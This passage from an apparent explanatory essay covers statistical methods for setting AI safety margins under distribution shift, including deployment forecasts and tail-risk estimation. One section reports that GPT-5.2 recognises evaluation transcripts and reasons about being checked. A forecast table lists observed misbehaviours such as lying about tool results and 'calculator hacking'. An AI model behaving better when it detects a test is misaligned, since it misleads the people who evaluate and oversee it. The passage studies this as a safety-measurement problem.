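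Updating the radius during deployment can help. In a run of 1,500 time points with an abrupt change, a method that adjusted the radius as results came in kept the true distribution within it 94.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a fixed correction. The adjusting method still took 123 observations to recover after the change. Whether that is fast enough depends on how much harm the system can do in 123 tasks.

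The training objective can shrink a learned radius too. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) describes an investment study in which a radius was trained partly to cover forecast errors and partly to produce good portfolios. Guo argues that a fixed radius large enough for volatile markets is too cautious in calm ones. The learned radius was on average about 31% smaller than the fixed one and gave nearly the same returns, but it covered only 75.5% of forecast errors against a target of 90%. Although an investor might accept that trade, the developer of a system with a firm safety limit should not let performance influence the radius.

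### Radii by assumption

The remaining option is to assume a radius. *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties* (Cherenson, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety filter that does this. A fast controller drives the vehicle, and the filter switches to a cautious backup controller at the last moment when switching is still safe. To find this moment, the filter simulates many journeys for each possible switching time, with random disturbances such as steering errors.

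The real disturbances may differ from the simulated ones. The researchers assume that they lie within an ∞-Wasserstein ball of known radius β, so that each simulated disturbance is at most β away from a real one. If a change of one unit in the disturbance can reduce the clearance from an obstacle by at most L, the true clearance may be up to Lβ less than the simulated clearance. The filter therefore counts a simulated journey as a failure if the vehicle comes within Lβ of an obstacle. The proof is

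worst probability of a collision in the ball ≤ simulated probability of a clearance of Lβ or less,

and it turns a search over infinitely many distributions into a wider berth around each obstacle. From the number of failures, the filter calculates an upper bound on the failure probability and picks the latest switching time for which that bound is acceptable.

In 50 simulated half-laps of a racing circuit with realistic disturbances, the fast controller alone finished safely 76% of the time, and adding the filter raised this to 92%. For a fighter jet flying through a canyon, the filter raised the rate from 40% to 88%.

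All of this depends on β. In the tests with a simpler vehicle, the researchers created the shift by moving each disturbance by exactly β, so they knew that their radius was right. They suggest that users who don't know β treat it as a tuning parameter that trades performance against robustness. In one set of 25 runs, the simpler vehicle was safe in 96% of runs with a radius of either 0.05 or 0.5, but the larger radius increased its average journey from 7.5 to 10.1 seconds and its use of the backup controller from 20% to 33%.

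An assumed radius can be sound, since an engineer may know a lot about how far a steering system can drift. But the developer should translate the radius into a shift that other people can judge. For the agent, choosing a radius of 0.05 nats and letting only the mix of tasks change means assuming that unusual tasks will never exceed 7.8% of the total. A sales manager may know enough to judge whether that limit is realistic, but is unlikely to be able to judge a radius given in nats.

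### A margin for cars that turn

Long and colleagues show what happens to a margin when conditions do shift and the size of shift it allows for is a guess. They compare conformal prediction with Wasserstein methods, which do nearly the same job. Both take a list of past errors and calculate a threshold that the next error should stay below with, say, 90% probability. Since the list is finite, its 90th percentile may be too low. Conformal prediction corrects for this by going further up the list, for example to the 93.4th percentile with 1,000 past errors. The Wasserstein method keeps the 90th percentile and adds a fixed amount to it.

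When there is no shift, Long and colleagues prefer conformal prediction because its correction works for any distribution, whereas the Wasserstein radius depends on constants that are usually unknown. To allow for shift, both methods need an extra number, the *shift budget*. If deployment errors are within an ∞-Wasserstein distance η of past errors, adding η to the threshold restores the guarantee.

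They tried this on recordings of real traffic. A simple model predicted where a vehicle would be in six seconds by assuming that it kept its current speed and direction. The error was the distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions, and the margin was the radius of a circle around the predicted position. They calibrated the margin on 1,000 vehicles driving straight, tested it on turning vehicles and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions:

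| Method | Shift budget | Margin | Turning vehicles inside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal prediction | None | 20.3 m | 66.9% |
| Conformal prediction with an ∞-Wasserstein budget | 8 m | 31.1 m | 91.8% |
| Conformal prediction with a Lévy–Prokhorov budget | 5 m and 5% of cases | 36.7 m | 96.9% |

The ordinary margin was supposed to cover 90% of cases but missed a third of the turning vehicles. The margin with an 8 m budget met the target. However, Long and colleagues do not explain how they chose 8 m, and nobody could have calculated it from the vehicles driving straight. In a similar experiment with corrupted photographs, they chose one of their budgets so that a method would reach 90% coverage on the mildest corruption, which requires already having the corrupted photographs. That budget was enough for mild corruption but too small for severe corruption. In their conclusion,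 they call estimating the budget from data an open problem.

The 8 m allowance for shift was also too small. The 90th percentile of the error was 20.2 m for vehicles driving straight and 29.7 m for turning ones, a gap of 9.5 m. For a single measurement such as this error, the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the largest gap between matching percentiles, so the true distance was at least 9.5 m and the guarantee did not apply. The 31.1 m margin still worked because the other 23.1 m, the threshold for straight driving, included almost 3 m for sampling error. With unlimited data on straight driving, the allowance for sampling error would disappear and the margin would shrink to 20.2 + 8 = 28.2 m, which would cover less than 90% of turning vehicles.

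A larger budget isn't always better. When the same researchers calibrated on Boston and tested on Singapore, the 90th percentile differed by only 0.2 m, so almost all of an 8 m budget would have been unnecessary. The right size depends on which shift is coming, and whoever sets the budget has to know that a change of manoeuvre matters much more than a change of city.

Even the right budget gives an impractically wide margin. A circle with a radius of 31 m covers both sides of most roads, and a car that had to avoid all of it could hardly drive in traffic. Much of the problem comes from the prediction model, which assumes that no vehicle ever turns. A model that detected a vehicle starting to turn could use a wide margin for that vehicle and a narrower one for the rest, much as Rahaman and colleagues do with sideways speed.

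### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

A common complaint about this approach is that it guards against shifts that will never happen. For example, with a radius of 0.05 nats and no restriction on what may change, the agent's worst failure rate is 2.9%. In the distribution that produces this rate, only 3.3% of tasks are unusual, but the agent fails on 44% of them instead of 5%, and on 1.5% of ordinary tasks instead of 0.1%. It is hard to think of a group of customers who would have this effect. A developer who rejected the agent because of this rate might be giving up a useful product for no benefit.

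Defenders of worst-case methods reply that the problem is how she defined the set. If she doesn't believe that failure rates could rise ninefold or more while the mix barely changes, they say, she should exclude distributions where that happens. Subbaswamy and colleagues restricted their set in this way when they held patients' ages fixed and let only the ordering of tests vary. For the agent, allowing only the mix to change reduces the worst failure rate to 0.48%.

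The reply is right about this example, but each restriction assumes something about the world, and the margin is only as reliable as that assumption. If a software update breaks one of the agent's tools, failure rates could rise ninefold with no change in the mix, and the 0.48% would be badly wrong. A developer should therefore look at the worst distribution as well as its failure rate, and ask what could cause it. If the cause would be a broken tool, she can exclude that distribution once she can detect broken tools. If nobody can think of a cause, excluding it is reasonable but less well justified.

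Worst-case margins can also be too small, contrary to the complaint's assumption that they are large. The budget for turning cars was smaller than the shift, and Guo's learned balls did not contain the true distribution most of the time when the model's assumptions failed. In those cases, what actually happened was worse than the worst case in the set. A single margin can be too large for some shifts and too small for others, as 8 m would be if a developer set it aside for every change of city or manoeuvre.

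The method is also pessimistic because it ignores how likely each distribution in the set is, and better restrictions can't fix this. It gives full weight to a deployment with 7.8% unusual tasks, even if almost all deployments have 3%. That makes sense if an attacker is looking for the agent's weaknesses, since they will send more of any kind of task that makes it fail. It makes less sense if shifts are random, and a developer with records of past shifts can do better by using them.

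### When the tests fit more than one explanation

So far, the developer could calculate the agent's failure rate for every distribution in the set, but sometimes the tests don't provide enough information to do this. Suppose every unusual task in testing was long and also used a rare file format. The agent failed on 5% of these tasks, but the developer can't tell whether the length or the format caused the failures. In deployment, 2% of tasks are again both long and in the rare format, but another 30% are long and in an ordinary format. If the format causes the failures, the agent will fail on 0.198% of tasks, the same as in testing. If the length causes them, it will fail on 1.67%. More tests of the same kind would not help the developer choose between these explanations, because both predict the same test results.

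Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem for models that predict a number from several inputs. They assume that the inputs shift between environments while the relation between inputs and outcome stays linear and fixed. A hidden factor may affect both the inputs and the outcome, which can make their correlation misleading. An input's true effect can be estimated from the data if the input varies enough across training environments. But if deployment shifts the inputs in a direction that never varied in training, several versions of the relation fit the training data and give different errors in deployment.

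Kostin and colleagues therefore take the worst case twice:

max over explanations θ that fit the training data of [max over Q in U(θ) of (error under Q)].

The inner maximum is ordinary distributional robustness, with a set U(θ) that depends on which explanation is true. The outer maximum allows for not knowing which one is. For the agent, it is 1.67%. The lowest value any model can achieve for the whole expression is the best robustness that any method can guarantee from those data.

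Existing methods, which assume the data have settled which explanation is right, provably fall short of this optimum in the linear case. On real gene-expression data, these methods fell further behind as more of the test data came from environments unseen in training, and a method that allowed for several explanations did better. The user still has to supply an upper bound on the size of the shift, so they still have to choose a radius. They may also not know which explanation is right, and a larger radius doesn't fix that.

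The developer can fix this by testing the agent on long tasks in ordinary formats, which the reference distribution didn't contain. By the rule of three, about 60 such tasks without a failure would rule out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence.

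## Learning the likely size of the shift from earlier deployments

A developer who has released similar systems before can compare each one's failure rate in use with its failure rate in tests. With enough of these comparisons, she can estimate a prior over shifts. In an earlier example, s = 30% had a probability of 10%, but no evidence supported that figure.

She can assume that shifts follow a simple statistical model and use the records to estimate how strong they are, or she can skip the model and treat past errors as a sample of future ones. Using a model requires records from fewer deployments, but the model has to be roughly right.

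### Shifts with no preferred direction

Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Calibrated inference*, model a shift as the sum of many small random changes. They divide everything that can happen into m pieces of equal probability and draw a random positive weight for each piece, independently and from the same distribution. They multiply each piece's probability by its weight and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The n observed cases come from this altered distribution.

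The central assumption is symmetry, meaning that every piece is as likely as any other to gain or lose probability, so the shift favours neither harmful nor harmless cases. A worst-case set instead assumes that probability moves to wherever it does the most damage. Jeong and Rothenhäusler have in mind shifts that nobody steers, such as those from measurement errors and convenience sampling.

Under this assumption, the average of any quantity over the n cases differs from its true average with variance

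V/n + τ²V, where τ² = (variance of the weights) / (m × their squared mean).

V is the quantity's variance from case to case. V/n is the usual sampling error, and τ²V is the effect of the shift. The shift's strength, τ, is the same for every quantity, so a developer can estimate it from quantities she can observe and apply it to a failure rate she can't observe.

If half of all cases have some feature, a τ of 0.1 means the feature's share typically moves from 50% to about 45% or 55%. For the agent, the same τ gives the 2% share of unusual tasks a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. After 10,000 tests, the overall failure rate has a standard deviation of 0.04 points from sampling and 0.44 points from the shift. The limit is 0.80 points above the measured rate, about 1.8 standard deviations, so the chance of exceeding it is about 4% if the rate is normally distributed.

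That 4% is unreliable, because the same curve implies a one in three chance that the agent's failure rate is below zero. A normal curve is a good approximation when many pieces contribute to the quantity. If the weights' standard deviation equals their mean, a τ of 0.1 corresponds to 100 pieces. All the agent's failures would fit into a fifth of one piece, so the model suits common outcomes much better than rare failures.

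Assuming the worst case can make a safety margin much wider than a random shift would typically require. *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference* (Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann, 2022) discusses both worst-case and random shifts. In its worst-case example, allowing for every shift within a relative entropy of r widens the interval for the mean of a normal quantity by √(2r) standard deviations in each direction, and someone has to fix r in advance. If a distribution is divided into 100 pieces whose weights vary by 30%, the relative entropy is about 0.045 nats. The worst shift of that size moves the mean by 0.3 standard deviations, while a random one typically moves it by 0.03.

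### Estimating the strength

Jeong and Rothenhäusler's method can estimate the strength of the shift, τ, from a single dataset if there are several reasonable ways to estimate the same quantity from it. In their simulation, eight regressions estimate the effect of one variable on another, each adjusting for different background variables. Without sampling error or shift, all eight would agree. Sampling error makes them differ by a predictable amount, and any further disagreement is a sign of shift. The fewer the estimates, the wider the resulting interval. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way when τ is known, 2.4 with eight independent estimates, and 4.3 with three.

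The estimates also need to be susceptible to different biases. Eight almost identical regressions would agree closely under any shift, so their agreement would be very weak evidence that they are accurate.

Data from several sites allow a more direct comparison. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, extend the model to many shifted distributions, some of which resemble each other. They find the weighted combination of old sites that best matches the data already available from a new site, such as how common each occupation is. The remaining mismatch measures the strength of the shift. They used this method to predict incomes in other US states from Californian and Puerto Rican data. As the share of Puerto Rican data grew, ordinary training produced less accurate predictions, but their method kept the error low by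 giving Puerto Rico little weight where it was a poor match.

Suppose the agent has failed on 0.2% of tasks at a bank and 0.8% at a hospital, and a new customer's tasks resemble a mix of 70% bank tasks and 30% hospital tasks. The predicted failure rate is 0.38%. If the observed features of the new tasks still differ from the mix by 0.05 standard deviations on average, the 95% interval extends 0.60 percentage points above the prediction, to 0.98%. That is just within the agent's limit, although the interval again relies on a normal curve, which isn't well suited to this calculation.

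The model includes conditional shift as well. The failure rate on one kind of task moves by about

τ × √(variance of failure on that kind / that kind's share of tasks).

The rates on rare kinds of task therefore move further. If the variances were equal, the rate on tasks that make up 2% of the total would move seven times as far as the rate on the other 98%. The agent's 5% rate on unusual tasks matters most to its margin, and according to this model it is also the rate most likely to change.

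### Does a visible shift predict a hidden one?

Before release, or early in a pilot, a developer can often see how the mix of inputs has changed but not whether the system now fails more often on each kind of input. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested whether the observed change helps predict the unobserved one in *Beyond Reweighting*. They used two projects in which psychology laboratories around the world repeated the same experiments, with 680 studies at 65 sites testing 25 hypotheses.

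For each pair of sites, Jin and colleagues predicted one site's result using the full results from the other site and only the participants' characteristics, such as age, education and political views, from the site being predicted. Each prediction was an interval meant to contain the result 95% of the time. Intervals that ignored shift contained it less often than that. Correcting for the different mix of participants didn't fix this and sometimes made it worse, so there was conditional shift even though the laboratories followed the same instructions. They also cite a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which differences between participants explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

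But the mix shift did predict the rough size of the conditional shift. Jin and colleagues divided each shift by the standard deviation of the quantity that shifted. After this standardisation, the conditional shift was usually smaller than the mix shift, and pairs of sites with a large mix shift tended to have a large conditional shift too. Without it, the pattern disappeared or became too unstable to be much use. Intervals that assumed the conditional shift was no larger than the mix shift contained the true result about as often as they should, and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

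The random-shift model explains why. If random disturbances affect everything equally, the visible and hidden parts should move by similar standardised amounts. In these experiments the hidden part moved less because the researchers always assigned participants to treatments at random, which kept one source of variation fixed. An AI agent's deployment has nothing comparable that is fixed by design, so a developer should probably treat the result as a typical size for the conditional shift, not as an upper bound.

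Even so, it has a large effect on the agent. In the pilot described earlier, 6% of tasks were unusual instead of 2%, a shift of 0.29 standard deviations. The change in mix alone gives a failure rate of 0.39%. A conditional shift of the same standardised size adds 1.25 percentage points and takes the agent to about 1.6%, well over its limit. To stay within 1% on this basis, the standardised shift must be below about 0.16, which for a feature shared by half of all tasks is a move of 8 percentage points. (One feature is a noisy guide, so in practice the developer would average over many.)

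Jin and colleagues limit their conclusion to natural shifts between studies that try to match each other. They say the random model may not apply when, for example, one study recruits students and another recruits only middle-aged people. Selling an agent to a new industry is closer to that example than to a careful replication.

### A prior over domains

An earlier method puts the prior directly on deployments, without modelling how they differ. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) assume that past and future domains, such as hospitals or cameras, are independent draws from one distribution over domains. The user picks a probability α, and the model is trained to minimise the α-quantile of its error rates across domains. With α = 0.9, the model's error rate should be at or below that quantile in nine domains out of ten.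 As α approaches 1, the method becomes one that minimises the worst-case error rate.

This is the 90% rule suggested earlier for the agent, except that the tail is estimated from records of earlier deployments. A developer who had run the agent for 200 customers could count how many saw a failure rate above 1%.

On wildlife photographs from 243 training cameras and 48 new ones, training for the 90% quantile reduced the loss at that quantile from 2.73 to 1.81 and the average loss from 1.31 to 0.98. Eastwood and colleagues caution that the new cameras may not be a typical sample, because the benchmark's designers tend to choose difficult ones. They also think the tails can't be meaningfully compared on benchmarks with only four or six domains.

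With few domains, the shape of the tail is a guess. The method smooths the observed error rates so that the tail extends past the largest one, and the amount of smoothing determines how far. The error rates also come from the domains used to train the model, so they need not have the same distribution as error rates in new domains, as *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points out. Keeping some domains out of training would solve this but leave even fewer to learn from.

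### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has published a detailed record of forecasts and outcomes for language models. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They picked user messages at random for the new model to answer, and a grading model checked the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing the results of a tool or encouraging emotional dependence. After release, the same grader checked real replies. The researchers used conversations only from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and excluded business accounts and anything with an attached file.

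The GPT-5.4 forecasts were a real test, although the team made the final predictions after the model's release. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after the model came out, and registered new predictions on 20 April, a day before any of them looked at the outcomes. They later corrected two mistakes, both of which had made their method look better than it was.

The typical error was small. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median factor of 1.5 across the releases. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

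| Misbehaviour | Forecast from simulation | Rate for the previous model | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Emotional reliance | 10.6 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 0.9 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

For 19 of the 20 categories, the forecast was within a factor of 5, which is the agent's whole margin. A 1.5-fold error would raise the agent's failure rate from 0.198% to 0.30%. A 21-fold error, like the one for calculator hacking, would raise it to about 4%. Calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something, is a minor fault. But nothing in the method prevents an equally large error in a more serious category.

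Williams and colleagues also compared their forecasts with a much simpler one, that the previous model's rate would continue. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Judging from the published rates, the simpler forecast had about the same median error, 1.5, and a largest error of about 5. The largest error matters most when setting a margin, so the previous model's rates would have been the better guide for GPT-5.4.

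The simulation is more useful when the rate of a behaviour changes substantially. It predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine that changed less. It can also find new behaviour, for which there is no old rate. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of simulated replies would have revealed it before release. A developer could forecast with both the simulation and the old rate, and base the margin on the higher forecast.

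### What the errors consist of

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to the simulated environment by running GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Since the conversations were of the same kind, any difference between its simulated and real replies had to come from the environment. They then measured the effect of the changed traffic by comparing GPT-5.4's simulated replies on its own conversations with those on GPT-5.2's. The two errors sometimes had opposite signs and partly cancelled.

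These figures may not carry over to other deployments. The factor of 21 mainly reflects how well OpenAI's simulator worked in spring 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed the fault it suspects was the main cause. The error of up to about 2.5 from changed traffic is closer to a pure mix shift, but it describes a popular chat product that was updated every few months. The first release of a new product could easily bring a larger shift.

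Agents are harder to simulate because their actions depend on files and services that keep changing. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A model trying to tell the simulated session from the real one initially mistook the simulated one for real 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had the original session, the code as it was at the time, a store of past tool responses and read-only access to online services. The simulations were then realistic, but they don't yet provide a record of forecast errors for agents across many releases.

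A developer without logs can use public conversations. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI data. For the agent, an error of 2.44 would mean a failure rate of 0.48%, well within the limit. This is surprisingly good for data that old, but WildChat consists of conversations with earlier OpenAI models, so it may match other companies' users less well, and it contains nothing like an agent's work.

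### How many deployments make a record?

All 20 forecasts come from one release, so although 19 of them were within a factor of 5, that doesn't mean a factor of 5 gives 95% protection.

Suppose the developer has errors from n past deployments, and that these and the next one are exchangeable, so that their order carries no information. Each of the n + 1 errors is then equally likely to be the largest. The next one is the largest with probability 1/(n + 1), so a margin equal to the largest past error covers the next deployment with probability of at least

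n/(n + 1).

Three deployments give 75%, nine give 90%, 19 give 95% and 99 give 99%. The rule requires no assumption about the shape of the tail. It is the same conformal correction that Guo applied to learned radii, in the case where the correction selects the largest value.

OpenAI's record has 60 results, from 20 categories in each of three releases. Sixty independent deployments would give a 98% probability of covering the next one. But the results for one release share a model, a simulator and the same few weeks of traffic, and a fault in the simulated browser could distort several categories at once. If the aim is to cover every category in the next release, the three releases count as only three past cases, and the probability is 75%. Reaching 95% would take another 16 releases. The three came out between November 2025 and March 2026, so at that pace 16 more would take about two and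 a half years, and by then results from the early models would be a poor guide to the new ones.

The 95% figure for 19 deployments is an average over all the records a developer might have collected, so the coverage she gets from her own record may be lower. If the deployments are independent, there is a 13.5% chance (0.9^19) that a margin equal to the largest of her 19 errors will cover fewer than 90% of future deployments. To be 95% sure of covering at least 95% of them, she needs records from 59 deployments.

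A company that sells one agent to many customers is in a better position, because each customer can count as a deployment and the company might have 19 records within months. If the largest ratio of actual to measured failure rate among those records were 4, the agent's factor of 5 would cover the next customer with a probability of at least 95%. This holds only if the next customer is like another draw from the same group. It doesn't hold for the first hospital after 19 law firms, or for any customer who receives a substantially different version of the agent.

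With fewer records, the developer has to either accept a lower probability that the margin is large enough or make an assumption about the tail of the distribution. Fitting a normal curve to three records can produce a 95% margin, but the 95% figure then depends mostly on the assumed curve.

### Failures too rare for the record

A record of past errors covers only failures that happen often enough to be measured. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. With a limit of 1%, the agent's developer can ignore failures this rare unless a single one would be a disaster, but a system that answers millions of requests a day will produce them regularly.

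Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much ordinary tests can miss. They put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the team sampled 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They draw answers from an unsafe version of the model, made by adjusting its internal activations, then reweight the results to estimate the original model's failure rate. A harmful answer that is a thousand times more likely under the unsafe version counts as a thousandth of a failure. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. It could estimate a failure probability of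 about one in 10,000 from 500 answers, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one failure.

They also found that harmless changes of wording can greatly increase the chance of a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully, but for the worst of 25 rewordings the chance was 19%. A safety margin of a factor of 5 would not come close to covering a change that large, and a developer who tests only one wording of each request learns little about how likely the model is to answer harmfully.

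Testing many wordings of a request helps predict the worst case. If a share F of test requests have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new requests exceeds it is 1 − F^n. Angell and colleagues checked this on 7,725 reworded requests, using 30% of them to accurately predict the worst case among the rest. However, they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same question could be in both groups. New users might also ask questions that nobody thought to include.

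Extrapolation can fail even without a shift. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examine a method that gives every test input a risk score, fits a straight line to the highest scores on a suitable scale, and extends the line to predict the worst score in a much larger deployment. They drew test and deployment messages from the same pool of real user messages marked as toxic, and scored each by the risk that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst score for all 11 models, by a factor of about 60 in one example chosen because the error was large.

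One cause is a rare kind of input that is missing from the tests. If one request in a hundred million makes a model comply with something it should refuse, a million tests will probably contain no such request, while ten billion uses will contain about a hundred. The line then describes only the other requests. To address this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst failures follow the line. In two artificial settings this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60, but on the toxic messages, where they tried to change the model as little as possible, the median reduction was a factor of 3.3. The idea is promising, but a developer who relies on it still has to assume that the training covered the kinds of input that matter.

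### Models that recognise tests

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, more testing won't reveal the resulting conditional shift, because the model may recognise the additional tests too.

Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The traditional tests often contained obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

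A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works, so Williams and colleagues also searched the model's written reasoning for thoughts about how its work was being checked. These thoughts appeared in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% to 76% of transcripts from tests designed to catch misbehaviour. The researchers also judged that such thoughts affected the model's decisions more often in those tests than in replayed conversations. The tests that matter most for safety were therefore among the worst affected. These figures are for a model from December 2025, and a more capable model might need fewer clues to recognise a test.

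Suppose the agent fails on 5% of unusual tasks when it recognises a test and on 20% in real use. If the mix of tasks stays the same, its overall failure rate is 0.50% instead of 0.198%, which a safety factor of 5 still covers. But the agent now reaches its limit when unusual tasks make up 4.5% of the mix, rather than 18.4%, so most of the room for the mix to change is gone.

Past deployments would reveal an effect like this if the agent's predecessors had it too, because those predecessors would have failed more often in use than in tests. But past deployments would understate the effect if each new version were better at recognising tests than the last. The errors would then grow from one release to the next, so their order would matter and the n/(n + 1) rule would no longer apply. For an established product, replaying real conversations avoids most of the problem. A developer launching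 a first product has no conversations to replay and no past errors to learn from, and is probably relying on the kind of hand-written test that GPT-5.2 almost always recognised.

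## Setting a margin when only part of the prior can be justified

Even without past errors to learn from, a developer may be able to justify some beliefs about deployment. For example, she might be 90% sure that at most 8% of tasks will be unusual, because the agent's contract covers routine work. She might also be certain that the share won't be lower than the 2% in testing. But she can't say which values between 2% and 8% are more likely, or how the remaining 10% of the probability is spread above 8%.

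Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, so she would have to invent the missing details, for instance by choosing a maximum-entropy prior. With *conservative Bayesian inference*, she instead takes every prior consistent with her statements (the *admissible priors*), updates each one on the data and reports the least favourable result.

Without data, the chance that the agent will exceed its limit is anywhere from 0% to 10%, because the remaining 10% could lie entirely below the breaking share of 18.4% or entirely above it. Now suppose that a pilot of 50 tasks includes three unusual ones. If the true share is s, the probability of this result is proportional to L(s) = s³(1 − s)⁴⁷. The worst admissible prior puts 90% on s = 2%, the value in her accepted range that makes the pilot's result least likely. It puts 10% just above 18.4%, the value that makes the result most likely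 among those that break the limit. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of exceeding the limit is then

0.1 × L(18.4%) / [0.9 × L(2%) + 0.1 × L(18.4%)] = 1.6%.

No admissible prior gives a higher chance. An admissible prior that puts the 90% on s = 6% gives 0.4%, but she has no evidence that favours it over the others.

The result depends on both of her statements. If she hadn't ruled out shares below 2%, the worst prior could put the whole 90% on a share of zero. Seeing three unusual tasks would rule out zero, leaving only the 10% above the breaking share, so her lowest confidence in the agent would fall to zero. Even with both statements, the pilot can't guarantee her any confidence that s is below 5%, however well it goes, because the whole 90% might lie between 5% and 8%.

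### Belief as a set of priors

The central idea of *imprecise probability* is to represent a belief by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* uses "lower envelope" for the lowest probability that any member of the set gives to a claim, and "upper envelope" for the highest. New evidence updates each member separately. For the developer, the lower and upper envelopes for the chance of exceeding the limit were 0% and 10% before the pilot, and 0% and 1.6% after it.

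Each additional statement about the prior shrinks the set of priors that fit. As the statements approach a complete prior, the results approach those of ordinary Bayesian inference, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

If the set of admissible priors is too large, a pilot can't narrow the assessor's estimate of s. Suppose the developer said only that s is between 0% and 100%. One admissible prior would then put all its probability on 30%, and no pilot result could change it. Philosophers call this problem *belief inertia*. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* examines it as a problem for imprecise probability, while Bradley argues that some imprecise probabilities still meet the requirements of rational belief better than ordinary ones. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem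 only if the assessor commits to part of a prior, such as the 90%.

The method comes from the assessment of safety-critical software. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, started from the observation that an expert can rarely be certain of a claim about reliability. A calculation by Strigini (2025) shows how much a small doubt can matter. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a mishap at one in ten million per mission, and the assessor is 90% sure that the analysis is right. If it is wrong, the chance could be one in a hundred. The average is

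90% × 10⁻⁷ + 10% × 10⁻² ≈ 10⁻³,

and almost all of it comes from the doubt. Strigini suggests adding a backup claim, for example that the chance is at most one in 10,000 even if the analysis is wrong. That would reduce the average to about one in 100,000, which is a much bigger improvement than refining the original analysis could bring.

Data can reduce the doubt too. If an assessor has confidence θ that a system's failure rate is at most ε, and the system then passes n independent tests, her lowest confidence that the rate is at most some higher value p is

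θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They asked how many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. The rule of three requires 275 million miles. An assessor who starts out 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than people needs only 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million. So a conservative method can require less testing than a standard one, but the reduction comes entirely from the assessor's prior confidence.

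### From winter driving to summer driving

The same method can transfer evidence from one set of conditions to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that has driven safely in a city through autumn and winter and will now drive there in spring and summer. The car and the roads stay the same, but the mix of weather, light and traffic changes. Assessors usually either count the earlier record in full or discard it, and the researchers wanted a way to give it partial weight.

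Let x_W be the probability that the car fails in a randomly chosen winter scenario, meaning an episode of driving, and x_S the same for summer. In the example, the assessor makes three statements:

P(x_W ≤ 0.0001) = 0.8

P(x_S ≤ 0.0001) = 0.8

P(x_S ≤ x_W) = 0.9

She is therefore 80% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000 in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The claim she wants to support is weaker, that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000. After w winter scenarios and n summer scenarios without a failure, her lowest confidence in the claim is

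C = min over F of [∫ (1 − x_W)^w (1 − x_S)^n dF over x_S ≤ 0.001] / [∫ (1 − x_W)^w (1 − x_S)^n dF over all x_W and x_S],

where F is any joint prior for the two rates that satisfies the three statements. The expression inside both integrals is the probability of the clean record for a given pair of rates. The fraction is ordinary Bayesian updating, and the minimum makes it conservative. There are infinitely many candidates for F, but the worst one concentrates all its probability on a few points, so the calculation comes down to simple arithmetic.

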